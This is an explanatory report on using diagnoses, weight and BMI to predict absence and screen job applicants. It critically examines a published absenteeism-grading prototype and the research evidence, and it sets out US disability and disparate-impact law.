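# Diagnoses, weight and height as predictors in automated hiring, and the law on disability discrimination

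## What are health and body-measure predictors, and how do they get into hiring?

A predictor is information about a person that a statistical model uses to produce a score. Health predictors describe illness, treatment or disability, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a history of sick leave. Body-measure predictors are height, weight and body mass index (BMI), a number calculated from the two. Doctors and insurers have long used such information to forecast illness and its cost. Employers are interested in the same forecasts because ill workers miss work. A model that estimates how much work an employee will miss can in principle also score a job applicant, if someone supplies the applicant's details.

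The model then becomes part of a hiring screen, meaning any step that sorts or rejects applicants before a person decides whom to hire.

### From attendance records to a rejection

An automated screen starts with past workers. The employer, or a firm that sells it software, gathers records on people who have already done the job and picks an outcome to predict, such as hours absent, injuries, or whether the worker quit within a year. The outcome fills one column of a table and the predictors fill the rest. A learning program searches the table for a rule that gets from the predictors to the outcome with as little error as possible. After that, the employer can enter the predictors for someone new and the rule will return a score. The last step is a cut-off: applicants on the wrong side of it go no further. (Some employers rank applicants by score and work down the list, which has much the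 same effect on whoever is at the bottom.)

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Absenteeism at work* (2018) is a small public example of such a table. It covers 36 workers at a courier company in Brazil between July 2007 and July 2010. The outcome is hours absent, and the predictors include the medical reason for each absence, weight, height, BMI, age, number of children, smoking, drinking and the distance from home to work. Academic researchers used the data, and everyone in it was already employed. An employer could know an applicant's weight and commuting distance before hiring, but not the reasons for any later absences.

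Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program working on a table like this one produced the following rule:

expected hours absent per year = 20 + 3 × (BMI − 25) + 40 × (1 for a diagnosed back disorder, 0 for none)

An applicant with a BMI of 30.4 and no back diagnosis scores 20 + 16.2, or 36.2 hours. With the diagnosis, the same applicant scores 76.2 hours. The diagnosis changes the outcome for this applicant if the employer sets the cut-off at 60 hours but not at 80, and the data don't determine which cut-off to use.

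Real models seldom fit on one line. In *Predicting Health-Related Absenteeism with Machine Learning*, Piciga and Kukar (2024) compared several methods on the sick leave of employees at a Slovenian company and got the best results from gradient boosted regression trees. This method adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. The weight such a model gives a diagnosis is much harder to read off than the 40 hours above.

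### Diagnosis codes and body mass index

Diagnoses usually enter a model as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains. A code records why someone was ill or saw a doctor. Health systems use the codes for clinical records, death statistics and payment. The current international edition, ICD-11, came into effect in 2022 and has more than 17,000 diagnostic categories, according to the WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026). A model builder can keep the detailed codes or group them into broader categories. The Brazilian table uses only 21 broad ICD categories, with one value for all mental and behavioural disorders and another for pregnancy, childbirth and the weeks after birth. Seven more values cover entries without an ICD code, including physiotherapy, blood donation and unjustified absence.

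Diagnosis codes are an awkward input for forecasting attendance, and were not designed for it. ICD-11 lets a clinician mark a condition as suspected, ruled out, or part of the family history, so a code does not always mean that the person has the disease. A missing code proves little either. A fact sheet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2024) reports that clinicians under-code obesity in insurance claims. The fact sheet also introduces new American codes, E66.811 to E66.813, which grade obesity by severity and came into use on October 1, 2024. Body size can therefore enter a model as a diagnosis even when the table has no column for weight. A model trained on claims filed before that date would have no examples of the new codes.

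BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. In pounds and inches the formula needs a multiplier of 703. The CDC gives the example of an adult who is 5 feet 8 inches tall (68 inches) and weighs 200 pounds:

200 ÷ 68² × 703 = 30.4

Obesity begins at a BMI of 30, so this person is classified as obese. At 197 pounds, three pounds lighter, the person would have a BMI of 29.95 and would not be. If a model uses the obesity category, that small difference could affect whether the person gets the job. A model that uses BMI as a continuous number has no jump at 30, but its own cut-off can still separate applicants with nearly the same BMI.

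The CDC describes BMI as a reliable screening measure that correlates moderately to strongly with more direct measures of body fat. It also warns that BMI does not distinguish fat from muscle or bone, so a very muscular person may fall in the obesity range, and it advises considering BMI alongside an examination, laboratory results and medical history. An employer using BMI to screen applicants would have none of these unless it collected further medical information.

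### Three routes into a screen

An employer can get health and body measurements directly from the applicant. An online form may have boxes for height and weight, a questionnaire may have a question about how many sick days the applicant took last year, and a medical examination can measure what the applicant does not disclose.

An employer can also get the information from other sources, such as a former employer, a doctor, a company that sells data, or its own files if the applicant has worked there before. The law may still apply when the employer doesn't ask the applicant directly. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the federal agency that enforces US employment discrimination law. Its *Questions and Answers* on medical inquiries under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main US statute on disability discrimination, defines a "disability-related inquiry"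 to include asking a worker, or the worker's colleague, relative or doctor, about the worker's disability.

A model can also infer health from other data. For example, a screening program might receive work histories but no health information. If past workers with an eighteen-month gap between jobs later took more sick leave, the program will mark down applicants with such gaps. Some of these applicants were ill during that time, while others were raising a child or could not find work, but the program marks them all down. Nobody has asked a medical question or opened a medical file, and the applicant has no obvious way of knowing that health played any part.

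### Why employers want it, and what they already hold

Employers use these predictors mostly to limit costs. *Health and productivity as a business strategy*, a 2009 study of ten employers, combined questionnaire answers from 51,648 employees with 1,134,281 medical and pharmacy claims. It found that productivity lost to poor health, through absence and presenteeism (working while ill and getting less done), cost significantly more than medical care and drugs. Much of the productivity estimate relies on workers' own accounts of their performance, and presenteeism is hard to measure, but the finding helps explain why an employer might consider attendance as well as medical bills. An injury at work causes the same losses and often leads to a compensation claim.

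Many American employers have a further reason, because they pay for their workers' health care. *Using Predictive Modeling to Address Medical and Disability Claims*, from DMEC, a trade association for people who manage absence and disability, cites a finding that the 6% of employees at highest health risk account for around 46% of an organisation's medical and pharmacy costs. DMEC advises finding these people early and helping them before they need time off. But an employer that could make the same forecast about applicants could use it to avoid hiring those at high risk.

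Employers already hold much of the data for these predictors, at least about their own staff, in personnel files and attendance logs. The EEOC says they may ask for a doctor's note when someone takes sick leave, if they ask everyone for one. They also collect health information through requests for adjustments at work and voluntary health programmes, such as checks for high blood pressure.

Self-insured employers, which pay their workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance, hold the most detailed files. An Oklahoma State University dissertation, *Studying employee absenteeism due to health-related factors*, combined medical claims, pharmacy claims, personnel records and attendance data from three such employers. It focused on musculoskeletal disorders, which affect muscles, bones and joints and which it calls the leading cause of disability. The factors it linked to longer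 absences through machine learning included age, gender, salary, department and workload; other conditions such as diabetes, arthritis, heart disease and behavioural health problems; and details of treatment, such as the type of provider and the scans and laboratory tests. It also compared the variables that predicted long absences with those that predicted high medical costs.

The dissertation studied employees, whose claims their employer was already paying, to learn which kinds of care go with less absence. A company has no comparable records on job applicants. Piciga and Kukar also worked with existing staff, as do the programmes that DMEC describes. These sources show that employers and researchers can build absence models from health data, but they don't show how many employers use such models on applicants.

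### Four terms from discrimination law

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, race or disability. The term in European law is direct discrimination. An example is a manager rejecting an applicant because she has epilepsy, even though she could do the job.

Disparate impact requires no such motive. It arises when a rule that looks neutral harms a protected group and the employer cannot justify the rule. For example, a minimum height of 5 feet 8 inches for warehouse staff applies to everyone but excludes far more women than men. The nearest European term is indirect discrimination. In an archived document on hiring software, the EEOC (2025) describes the effect as a "disproportionately large negative effect" on a basis that Title VII prohibits. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination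 by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Once a plaintiff shows that a particular procedure has this effect, the employer must prove that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

The four-fifths rule is a quick test for disparate impact that compares the rates at which groups pass a screen. Suppose 180 of 300 men (60%) and 60 of 200 women (30%) meet the warehouse's height rule. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives what the US Department of Labor calls the impact ratio, here 0.5. A ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. The EEOC (2024) regulations treat this as a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very small numbers.

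The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, agencies usually don't examine the separate steps of a hiring process if its overall result shows no disparate impact. The exception is for steps that courts or agencies have found unrelated to similar jobs, and height and weight requirements are one of the two examples given. But the guidelines cover only disparate impact by race, sex and ethnic group. They expressly exclude the duties on disability in the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, and they predate the ADA by twelve years. A screen could pass the four-fifths test for women and for every ethnic group and still reject most applicants with diabetes.

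The guidelines may not last much longer. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that they are unlawful and unconstitutional, and the federal government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to them from its own regulations. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would remove the agency's standard for assessing disparate impact and its approved methods for justifying a test. People could still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, because that right is in the statute and an agency cannot repeal it.

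Reasonable accommodation is a change to the hiring process or the job that lets a disabled person take part. An employer might give a blind applicant a version of an online test that works with screen-reading software, or let a warehouse worker with a bad back use a lifting aid. A model trained on old attendance records is based on how much work people missed under the conditions they had, so it can't determine how much they would have missed with a lifting aid unless the records also cover work done with one.

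### Limits on asking and limits on deciding

Some laws restrict what an employer may find out, and others restrict the grounds on which it may reject someone. An employer can break either kind while complying with the other.

The ADA bars employers from asking disability-related questions or requiring medical examinations before a job offer, even when the question relates to the job. An employer can violate this rule by asking an applicant about her prescriptions, even if it ignores the answer and hires her. Title VII's disparate-impact rule instead limits how employers make hiring decisions, so a warehouse may be free to record applicants' heights and still be liable for rejecting short applicants.

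The first kind of limit can depend on timing, because an employer may lawfully know why an employee was off sick last month but have no right to ask an applicant the same question. It can therefore be lawful to hold the records that train a model but unlawful to ask applicants for the same details. An employer who still wants the prediction then has a reason to infer those details instead of asking for them. A limit on deciding can still apply if the employer then rejects the applicant.

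The two kinds of limit can also conflict. An employer needs to know which applicants are disabled to find out whether a screen rejects them more often than others, but it generally may not ask before making an offer.

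## How does a model built on absence records score a job applicant?

Employers seldom publish their hiring models, but one research team has described a design in enough detail for others to check it. *Integration of a machine learning model into a decision support tool* (Nath, Harfouche and colleagues, 2022) presents a prototype web form that grades job applicants on how much work they are likely to miss. The paper is a preprint, released in February 2022 before peer review at a journal. Nath and colleagues mention no employer that has used the form, and they say a firm elsewhere would have to adapt the model to its own workforce.

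The model was meant to spare hiring managers from going through every application by hand. A manager with no training in statistics would type in a candidate's details and get a grade of A+, B+ or C+. According to the model, a candidate with a C+ is likely to miss more work than the others.

### The courier company's records

The model is built on the Brazilian courier company's records in the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The table has 740 rows and 21 columns. Each row seems to describe one absence, so the 36 workers average about 20 rows each. Besides the health and personal details, the columns give the month, weekday and season of each absence and the average daily workload.

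*Employee Absenteeism* (Betancourt, 2022), a student analysis of a copy of the table, shows the first entries in each column. The first ten rows all date from July. Worker 11 appears in two of them, absent for 4 hours in one and 2 hours in the other. Both rows list the same weight (90 kg), height (172 cm), BMI (30) and distance from work (36 km).

The table contains few diagnoses. In Betancourt's copy, about 65% of the rows have no ICD disease category. Disorders of muscles, bones and joints account for 55 rows and injuries and poisoning for 40, but there are only four rows for circulatory disease, three for mental disorders, two for pregnancy and one for tumours. The tumour row records a 24-hour absence, and it is the only row from which a model could learn about cancer.

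### From a row to a grade

Nath and colleagues sorted the rows into three classes by hours absent: none (A+), moderate (1 to 15 hours, B+) and excessive (16 to 120 hours, C+). They describe A+ as an employee who is never absent and the hours as monthly, but the hours can't be monthly totals because worker 11 has two rows for the same July. The classes are based on the length of each absence, not on how much work a person misses overall. Someone who took twenty half-days off would have twenty B+ rows and 80 lost hours, while someone who took three days off once would have one C+ row and 24 lost hours.

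They then removed columns that an employer could not fill in for an applicant: season, month, weekday, length of service, performance against targets, and disciplinary failures. They kept the reason for absence and the workload. The reason is a category, so they split it into yes-or-no columns, one for each code.

They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to see which predictors mattered. A predictor's importance measures how much it helps the trees separate the classes. The ten highest importance values were as follows.

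| Predictor | Importance | Could an employer know it about an applicant? |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for absence, code 0 | 0.312 | No |
| Average daily workload | 0.180 | Only as a forecast for the job |
| Reason for absence, code 19 | 0.041 | No |
| Reason for absence, code 13 | 0.041 | No |
| Distance from home to work | 0.032 | Yes |
| Age | 0.031 | Yes |
| BMI | 0.030 | Yes, by asking or measuring |
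| Height | 0.029 | Yes, by asking or measuring |
| Weight | 0.028 | Yes, by asking or measuring |
| Transport expense | 0.026 | As an estimate |

The reason codes can't be obtained during the hiring process, although Nath and colleagues write of this list, "These can all be obtained during the hiring process." The three body measures add up to 0.087, well under a third of the value for code 0 alone. An importance value also has no direction, so the 0.030 for BMI doesn't show whether heavier workers had longer or shorter absences.

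The first four rows in Betancourt's printout belong to different workers but have the same workload, 239,554, which looks like a monthly figure for the whole company. If so, workload, the second most important predictor, doesn't describe the individual worker, and it may have let the model recover the month, which Nath and colleagues had removed.

The researchers trained four kinds of model on 70% of the rows and tested them on the other 30%. Multinomial logistic regression was the most accurate, at 0.932, followed by a support vector machine at 0.887, a neural network at 0.873 and a random forest at 0.869.

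Multinomial logistic regression gives each class a weighted sum of the predictors, apart from one reference class, and turns the sums into probabilities. With B+ as the reference class, and *a* and *c* as the sums for A+ and C+, the formula for C+ is:

probability of C+ = eᶜ ÷ (1 + eᵃ + eᶜ)

An applicant with *a* = −2 and *c* = −1 (made-up values) has a 9% probability of A+, 67% of B+ and 24% of C+, so the grade is B+. If the manager chooses a different reason for absence, one that adds 1.5 to *c*, the probability of C+ rises to 59% and the grade becomes C+, although nothing else about the applicant has changed.

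The final model used the reason for absence, workload, transport expense, distance, age, education, number of children, number of pets, drinking, smoking, weight and BMI. It left out height, but this makes little difference, because height can be calculated from weight and BMI. Worker 11 has a weight of 90 kg and a BMI of 30, and the square root of 90 ÷ 30 gives a height of 1.73 metres, within a centimetre of the height in the table.

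### What the 93% is worth

Whether an accuracy of 0.932 is high depends on how accurate a much simpler method would be. If most rows belong to one class, a program that always predicts that class will score well without using any information about anyone.

Nath and colleagues don't give the size of each class in their test data, but other figures make it possible to work it out. They report recall, the share of each class that the model got right, as 91% for A+, 100% for B+ and 27% for C+. Singer and Cohen (2020), in *An Objective-Based Entropy Approach for Interpretable Decision Tree Models*, worked with the same table and found that 6% of its rows have zero hours. Assume that the test data have the same 6%, and let *m* be the share of moderate rows. The remaining share, 0.94 − *m*, is excessive. Overall accuracy is each recall multiplied by the share of its class:

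0.91 × 0.06 + 1.00 × *m* + 0.27 × (0.94 − *m*) = 0.932

0.3084 + 0.73*m* = 0.932

*m* = 0.854

About 85% of the rows are therefore moderate, so a program that always answered "moderate" would be right about that often. The result doesn't depend much on the assumed share of zero-hour rows. If they made up 4% of the test data, *m* would be 87%, and at 8% it would be 84%.

The same shares give approximate counts for the 222 rows in the test data.

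| Class | Rows | Correct from the model | Correct from always answering "moderate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (A+) | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Moderate (B+) | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Excessive (C+) | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 222 | 207 | 190 |

The model gets 17 more rows right than the constant answer, and 12 of those 17 are rows with zero hours of absence. On the other 209 rows, the model is right on 195 (93%) and the constant answer on 190 (91%).

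Nath and colleagues compared their accuracy with that of an earlier model (0.923), not with the accuracy of always giving the same answer. They chose logistic regression partly because it never gave a C+ to an A+ or B+ row, and they took this to mean that the filter would not throw out good candidates. That was true in the test data, but the model gave a C+ to only about five of 222 rows and missed about 14 of the 19 long absences, the ones an employer would want to catch.

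The plain average of the three recalls is a fairer measure when the classes are uneven in size. The model scores 73% on it, while always giving the same answer scores 33%. Much of that gap comes from the A+ class, and the model had a very easy way of spotting A+ rows, so the gap is weaker evidence of skill than its size suggests.

### Code 0

The UCI Machine Learning Repository numbers the disease categories I to XXI and the other reasons for absence 22 to 28. Code 0 is not on its list, though the data file's header lists it as a value that occurs.

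Code 13 in the file must be disorders of muscles, bones and joints (category XIII), and code 19 must be injury and poisoning (category XIX). Code 0 must be something that isn't in the list. The list has 28 categories, so numbering them from zero would end at 27, but the file contains a code 28. Nath and colleagues give each code the name of the category one place too far down the list. They read code 0 as infectious and parasitic diseases (category I), code 13 as diseases of the genitourinary system (category XIV), and code 19 as external causes of illness and death (category XX). This would happen if someone numbered the categories from zero, as many programming languages do.

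Code 0 almost certainly marks a row with no absence. Singer and Cohen report that every row with an empty reason has zero hours, and Betancourt's printout shows one such row, for worker 36, with code 0 and 0 hours. The 16 rows under code 1, which covers infections, add up to 182 hours of absence in Betancourt's copy.

Code 0 has an importance of 0.312 because it is another way of recording that the hours were zero, so it separates the A+ rows from the rest. Statisticians call this leakage, which means that a model is trained or tested on information it would not have in actual use. A model that includes code 0 as a predictor can identify most zero-hour rows without forecasting anything.

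The zero-hour rows may not represent good attendance. The row for worker 36 also records a disciplinary failure. Betancourt's copy has 39 rows with a disciplinary failure, and their median absence is zero hours. Only about 44 of the 740 rows (6%) show zero hours, so most of those probably record disciplinary incidents, and some of the workers involved may have had many absences in other rows. In that case, the model's examples of an A+ employee are largely people the company had disciplined.

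If the form's menu used the preprint's mistaken names for the codes, a manager who chose "infectious and parasitic diseases" for an applicant would enter code 0, which would push the grade towards A+.

### A reason for an absence that hasn't happened

Each of the other reason codes gives the cause of an absence that has already happened, and an applicant has no such absence to enter. Nath and colleagues criticise an earlier model for using the season of the absence and disciplinary failures, which a hiring manager could not know. But their own model needs the reason for the absence, which a hiring manager could not know either.

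A manager filling in the form could guess at the applicant's medical history, but the grade would then depend partly on which illness the manager imagined. The manager could instead ask the applicant, but US law restricts such questions before a job offer.

Even an accurate medical history would not fit the model. Suppose an applicant once had a back injury and the manager enters code 13. In the training data, code 13 means that a back, joint or muscle disorder caused the recorded absence. The model would therefore estimate how long the applicant would be off once such a disorder had kept them from work. It could not estimate how likely the disorder was to do so, because the table has almost no rows for people who were well and came in. It would treat an applicant with a bad back who hasn't missed a day in ten years the same as one who is off every month.

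For a rare diagnosis, an applicant's grade could depend on one stranger's absence. The only tumour row in Betancourt's copy records 24 hours of absence, which puts it in the C+ class. The model would have had one example of cancer if that row was in the training data, and none if it was in the test data. Either way, an employer would learn nothing from the model about an applicant who has had cancer.

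Health may also explain only a minority of absences. Nath and colleagues themselves cite a 2005 survey in which personal illness accounted for 35% of unscheduled absences. The rest were due to family concerns, personal needs, stress and a sense of entitlement to time off.

Other researchers using the table have left out the reason for absence. *Demonstrating Rosa* (2020), which presents a product for removing bias from data, also treats the courier records as a hiring problem, but drops the type and season of absence before fitting a model. Singer and Cohen removed the reason because it is available only in retrospect. They add that most organisations don't record the medical reason, on privacy and ethical grounds.

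Their results give some idea of how well a model can predict absence without it. They divided the rows into four classes: no absence, under 8 hours, 8 to under 40 hours, and 40 hours or more. The largest class held 57% of the rows, and their best model reached an accuracy of 72%. A neural network they compared it with scored 57%, the same as always choosing the largest class. On the longest absences, the best model had an AUC of 0.65 and the next best had 0.54. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

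Even these figures overstate how well the model would work in hiring. Singer and Cohen studied existing staff and kept the month, the performance targets and the disciplinary column. Disciplinary failure was the first split in every pattern their best model produced, and if it marks the zero-hour rows, it reintroduced some of the leakage.

Studies of this table report very different results for how well absence can be predicted. Llamas Blázquez (2025), in *Predicting workplace absenteeism using machine learning*, kept the reason codes and separated prolonged absences from typical ones with 84% accuracy. But the model's predictions of the exact length of absences up to 30 hours had an R² of 0.13, meaning they accounted for 13% of the variation. Singer and Cohen cite two earlier studies of the same records, also with the reason included, that reported R² values of 0.90 and 0.99. The studies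 prepared the data differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but such a wide range on one small public table is a reason to distrust any single figure. Larger studies with better health data are a more reliable guide to how well illness predicts absence.

### Thirty-six people

The table has 740 rows but covers only 36 workers. Betancourt's printout repeats a worker's weight, height, BMI and distance from home in multiple rows. A weight of 90 kg and a distance of 36 km may be enough to distinguish worker 11 from everyone else in the company.

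Nath and colleagues describe a 70/30 split of the data into training and test sets but don't say whether they kept each worker's rows together. If they split the rows at random, nearly everyone with a typical number of rows would have had some in both sets. For a worker with 20 rows, the chance that all of them landed in the training data is 0.7 to the power of 20, or less than one in a thousand. The model could then do well in the test by matching rows to workers already in the training data. For example, if the worker who weighs 90 kg and lives 36 km away had mostly short absences in the training data, the model could correctly predict a short absence in that same worker's test rows.

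Applicants are not in the model's training data. To find out how well it would predict their absences, a researcher would have to hold back every row for some of the workers, train on the others, and test on those held back. Nath and colleagues report no such test, so we can't tell how much of their reported accuracy would hold for new people. The test would also be weak, because holding back 30% of the 36 workers would leave only about 11 people to test on.

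The same problem affects claims about body size. Singer and Cohen report a pattern for workers no taller than 167 cm, with a BMI of 24 or more, no disciplinary failure and relatively high performance. At the beginning of the year, every absence in this group lasted at least a day but less than a working week. They found the difference from other workers of similar build statistically significant, and suggest a programme on healthy food and an active lifestyle. But the pattern covers nine rows, which could come from one or two people. Some may not be real absences, because Singer and Cohen added artificial rows to the rare classes in their training data, using a standard technique that blends existing rows. A significance test that treats the nine rows as independent will overstate the evidence if most of them come from one worker with a recurring complaint.

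### The journal version and a later critique

In July 2022, Nath, Wang and colleagues published a revised version, *Incorporating a Machine Learning Model into a Web-Based Administrative Decision Support Tool*, in the journal *Information*. They turned from applicants to current employees, proposing that managers use the form to anticipate absences and adjust workloads. In their example, raising an employee's workload slightly changes the grade.

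They also chose a different model, a support vector machine, with recalls of 100% for A+, 85% for B+ and 77% for C+. Given the class shares worked out above, its overall accuracy is about 85%, no better than answering "moderate" every time. An employer might still prefer it to the first model, because it finds about three-quarters of the long absences and the first found about a quarter. But it gets 15% of the moderate rows wrong. In a set of 222 rows, that would be about 28 mistakes, against about 15 long absences correctly found. If most of those mistakes were graded C+, most of the people with a C+ would belong in B+.

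The change of purpose removes the medical question from the job application. The reason for an absence is still missing, though, because a manager can't know why a current employee will be off next month either.

*A time-series classification framework for individual-level absenteeism prediction under severe class imbalance* (Li, Roughan and Karunarathne, 2026) makes this objection to the field as a whole and cites the journal version as an example. In these studies the predictors and the outcome come from the same moment, so the absence has already happened by the time anyone has the predictors. Li and colleagues instead use a worker's attendance over a past period, such as 40 or 80 days, to predict the next five days. They also split the data by worker, so that nobody appears in both training and testing.

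The researchers could find no public daily attendance records, so they simulated some. They removed the zero-hour rows from the courier table, which they regard as markers of no event, spread the remaining absences over a calendar, and added 964 artificial workers to the original 36. The simulated workers are present on 97.69% of days, so always answering "present" would be right even more often than in the preprint. With one common training setting, the model predicted that nearly everyone would be present and identified only 12% of the absences. With better settings, it reached a balanced accuracy of about 79% on the test data. Balanced accuracy is the average of two percentages, the share of present days predicted correctly and the share of absent days predicted correctly, so always answering "present" would score 50%.

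Adding personal details such as age and BMI did not significantly improve the predictions. Li and colleagues describe drawing each simulated worker's BMI and absence rate from separate, unlinked distributions, so the simulation could hardly have shown that body size predicts absence, even if it does among real workers. They say the results show whether the method works, not how accurate it would be in a real company.

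This design better matches how an employer would use a forecast, but only for current employees. An applicant has no attendance record with the company, so the employer would need weeks of daily records from a previous job to use the model.

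## How well do diagnoses and body size predict absence, and who is wrongly rejected?

The courier company's 36 workers are too few to settle whether illness or weight predicts absence. Most researchers who have followed much larger workforces agree that workers with obesity or chronic illness miss more work on average. But workers within each group differ so much that the average doesn't reliably predict how much work any one applicant will miss.

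### Average absence by body size

*Body mass index and risk of sick leave* (Amiri and Behnezhad, 2019) pooled 23 longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. Obesity raised the risk of sick leave by a factor of 1.30, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of 1.19 to 1.42. For overweight workers, with a BMI of 25 to 30, the factor was 1.09. The evidence is firmest for long absences. An earlier review, *The relationship between overweight and obesity and sick leave*, found that obesity predicted long spells of sick leave in seven of eight studies, while five studies of short spells gave inconsistent results.

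Studies differ on how many extra days obese workers take off. Live Science's *Obese Employees Take More Sick Leave* describes a study of 625 London Underground staff who drove or controlled trains. Obese workers averaged nine days off a year, and those of healthy weight averaged five. In *Indirect costs constitute a major part of the total economic burden*, Vesikansa, Mehtälä and colleagues (2025) linked health examinations of 3,914 Finns of working age to about five years of national records. Counting only absences of more than ten days, they found an average of 5.8 days a year at normal weight and 10.9 at a BMI of 30 to 35. *Obesity-attributable costs of absenteeism among working adults in Portugal* puts the excess absence at 66%, with a wide confidence interval of 13% to 144%. In *Obesity and sickness absenteeism among health workers in a private hospital*, a South African study, staff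 who moved into a higher BMI category did not take significantly more or less sick leave.

The largest American figures come from *Work loss among privately insured employees with overweight and obesity* (Shinde, Tran and colleagues, 2024), which used absence records for 74,157 employees whose medical claims included a diagnosis code for BMI. Average absence rose from 262 hours a year at normal weight to 285 at a BMI of 30 to 35 and 304 at 40 or more. These totals are probably so high because some employers' records include holidays. After adjustment for age, sex, industry and full-time status, the increases were 7% and 14%. Ten more years of age was associated with an 8% increase, about as much as a BMI of 30 to 35. Employees who made nondurable goods lost 32% fewer hours than those who made durable goods, a bigger difference than that between the heaviest employees and those of normal weight.

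Shinde and some colleagues work for Eli Lilly, and some of Vesikansa's co-authors work for Novo Nordisk. Both companies sell weight-loss drugs, so they have an interest in showing that obesity is expensive. Their results point in the same direction as the wider literature, so this conflict of interest calls for more caution about the cost estimates than about the association itself.

### Average absence by illness

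In at least one workforce, having two or more chronic conditions was associated with a larger difference in sickness absence than obesity was. *Physical working conditions and subsequent sickness absence* covers 3,542 municipal employees in Helsinki aged 19 to 39. Those with no chronic condition averaged 15.3 days of sickness absence a year, those with one averaged 22.5, and those with two or more averaged 33.2. Employees without obesity averaged 19.5 days, and those with obesity averaged 31.3. These averages are not adjusted for age, occupation or anything else.

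Some of the predictive value of BMI comes from illnesses and symptoms that accompany a high BMI. In another Helsinki study, *The association between pain and diagnosis-specific long-term sickness absence*, overweight employees had long absences at 1.42 times the rate of employees with a healthy weight. But overweight employees without pain had 1.02 times the rate of pain-free employees with a healthy weight, which is no clear difference. Employees with both obesity and chronic pain had 3.49 times the rate. An employer that sees only BMI can't tell who has pain.

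People with the same diagnosis can also miss very different amounts of work. All 52 people in a small Swiss study, *Cost of illness analysis in individuals with overweight or obesity*, had chronic low back pain and a BMI above the normal range. Over three months, 36 of them reported no absence from work, and the other 16 reported between 1 and 47 days. A model whose only inputs were back pain and excess weight would have given all 52 similar scores.

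### From a group average to one applicant

Vesikansa and colleagues also report the standard deviation of absence, which measures how far individuals typically lie from their group's average. It was 17.8 days at normal weight and 26.1 days at a BMI of 30 to 35, while the two groups' averages differed by only 5.1 days.

These numbers give a rough estimate of how much of the variation in absence the weight group accounts for. Normal-weight people made up about 70% of the two groups combined, so the variance between the groups is 0.70 × 0.30 × 5.1², or about 5.5. The average variance within the groups, weighted by group size, is about 425.

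5.5 ÷ (5.5 + 425) = 0.013

Weight group therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation in days absent. Some of that 1% is due to age, because the group with obesity averaged 45 years old and the normal-weight group 38.

Over the study period, 33.8% of people with a BMI of 30 to 35 took at least one long sick leave, compared with 26.3% of those at normal weight. If one person is picked at random from each group, there is a 58% chance that both or neither took a long leave, a 25% chance that only the person with obesity did, and a 17% chance that only the person of normal weight did. An employer choosing between the two by weight would often gain nothing, and would sometimes choose the worse attender.

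### What better models achieve

A model can do better than this by combining many predictors. *Long-term sickness absence in a working population* (van der Burg, van Kuijk and colleagues, 2020) used questionnaires from 11,221 Dutch workers aged 45 to 64 to predict who would miss 28 or more working days in the coming year. Of those who answered the follow-up survey, 5.7% did. The researchers then tested the model on 5,604 newly recruited workers, which is not done for many absence models. Its AUC was 0.76, meaning that it ranked a worker who later had a long absence above one who didn't about three times out of four.

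The final model has eleven predictors, and BMI is not one of them. They are age, sex, education, physical health, exercise, physical job load, whether the worker's skills match the job, recent major life events, self-rated ability to work, sick days in the previous year, and self-employment. Like the preprint's model of the courier data, it is a logistic regression. With only two outcomes, the formula for turning the score *s* into a probability is shorter:

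risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Take a 50-year-old woman with a medium level of education and fairly good physical health. She does little intensive exercise, has an undemanding job that suits her skills, rates her work ability as good, and had no major life events or sick days last year. With the published weights, her score is

−2.55 + 0.09 + 0.35 − 0.13 − 0.87 − 0.48 = −3.59

which gives a risk of 2.7%. If she had instead missed between 11 and 27 days last year, the model would add 1.35 to her score and her risk would be 9.6%. Her past absence multiplies the estimate by more than three, yet the model still gives her a better than 90% chance of avoiding a long absence.

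Nyberg, Elovainio and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting long-term sickness absence with employee questionnaires and administrative records*, combined health questions with employers' records to predict absences of 90 days or more within four years. Of the 3,197 shift workers in the study, all in Finnish hospitals and 88% of them women, 190 (5.9%) had such an absence. Eight questions on topics such as BMI, smoking, chronic diseases and self-rated health gave a C-index (equivalent here to the AUC) of 0.73. Records of working hours and workplace characteristics gave 0.71, and the two sources together gave 0.79. Nyberg and colleagues had no separate group of workers on which to test the model, so 0.79 may be somewhat too high.

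Even past absence predicts future absence less well among people who are already often absent. In *Predicting long-term sickness absence among employees with frequent sickness absence*, Notenbomer, van Rhenen and colleagues (2018) built models for 4,204 workers with at least three absences in the previous year. Nyberg and colleagues rate the models' performance as modest, with a C-index below 0.7.

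Company studies also find that much of the predictive information comes from attendance and the job. In Piciga and Kukar's study of a Slovenian company, the important predictors included current absence, performance evaluations, and the type and location of the job. Their best model significantly outperformed a forecast that repeated each worker's absence rate from the year before, but they concluded that the company's data were too coarse to improve the predictions further.

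Jayme, Lösel and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Machine Learning Methods for Predicting Employee Absences*, used data from a German occupational health consultancy. Their first dataset had 3,307 records and 58 predictors. The researchers added artificial records until five levels of absence were equally common, and nearly half of the final 6,285 records were artificial. A neural network sorted records into the five levels with 77% accuracy, but this doesn't show how accurate it would be in an ordinary workforce, where the levels are uneven.

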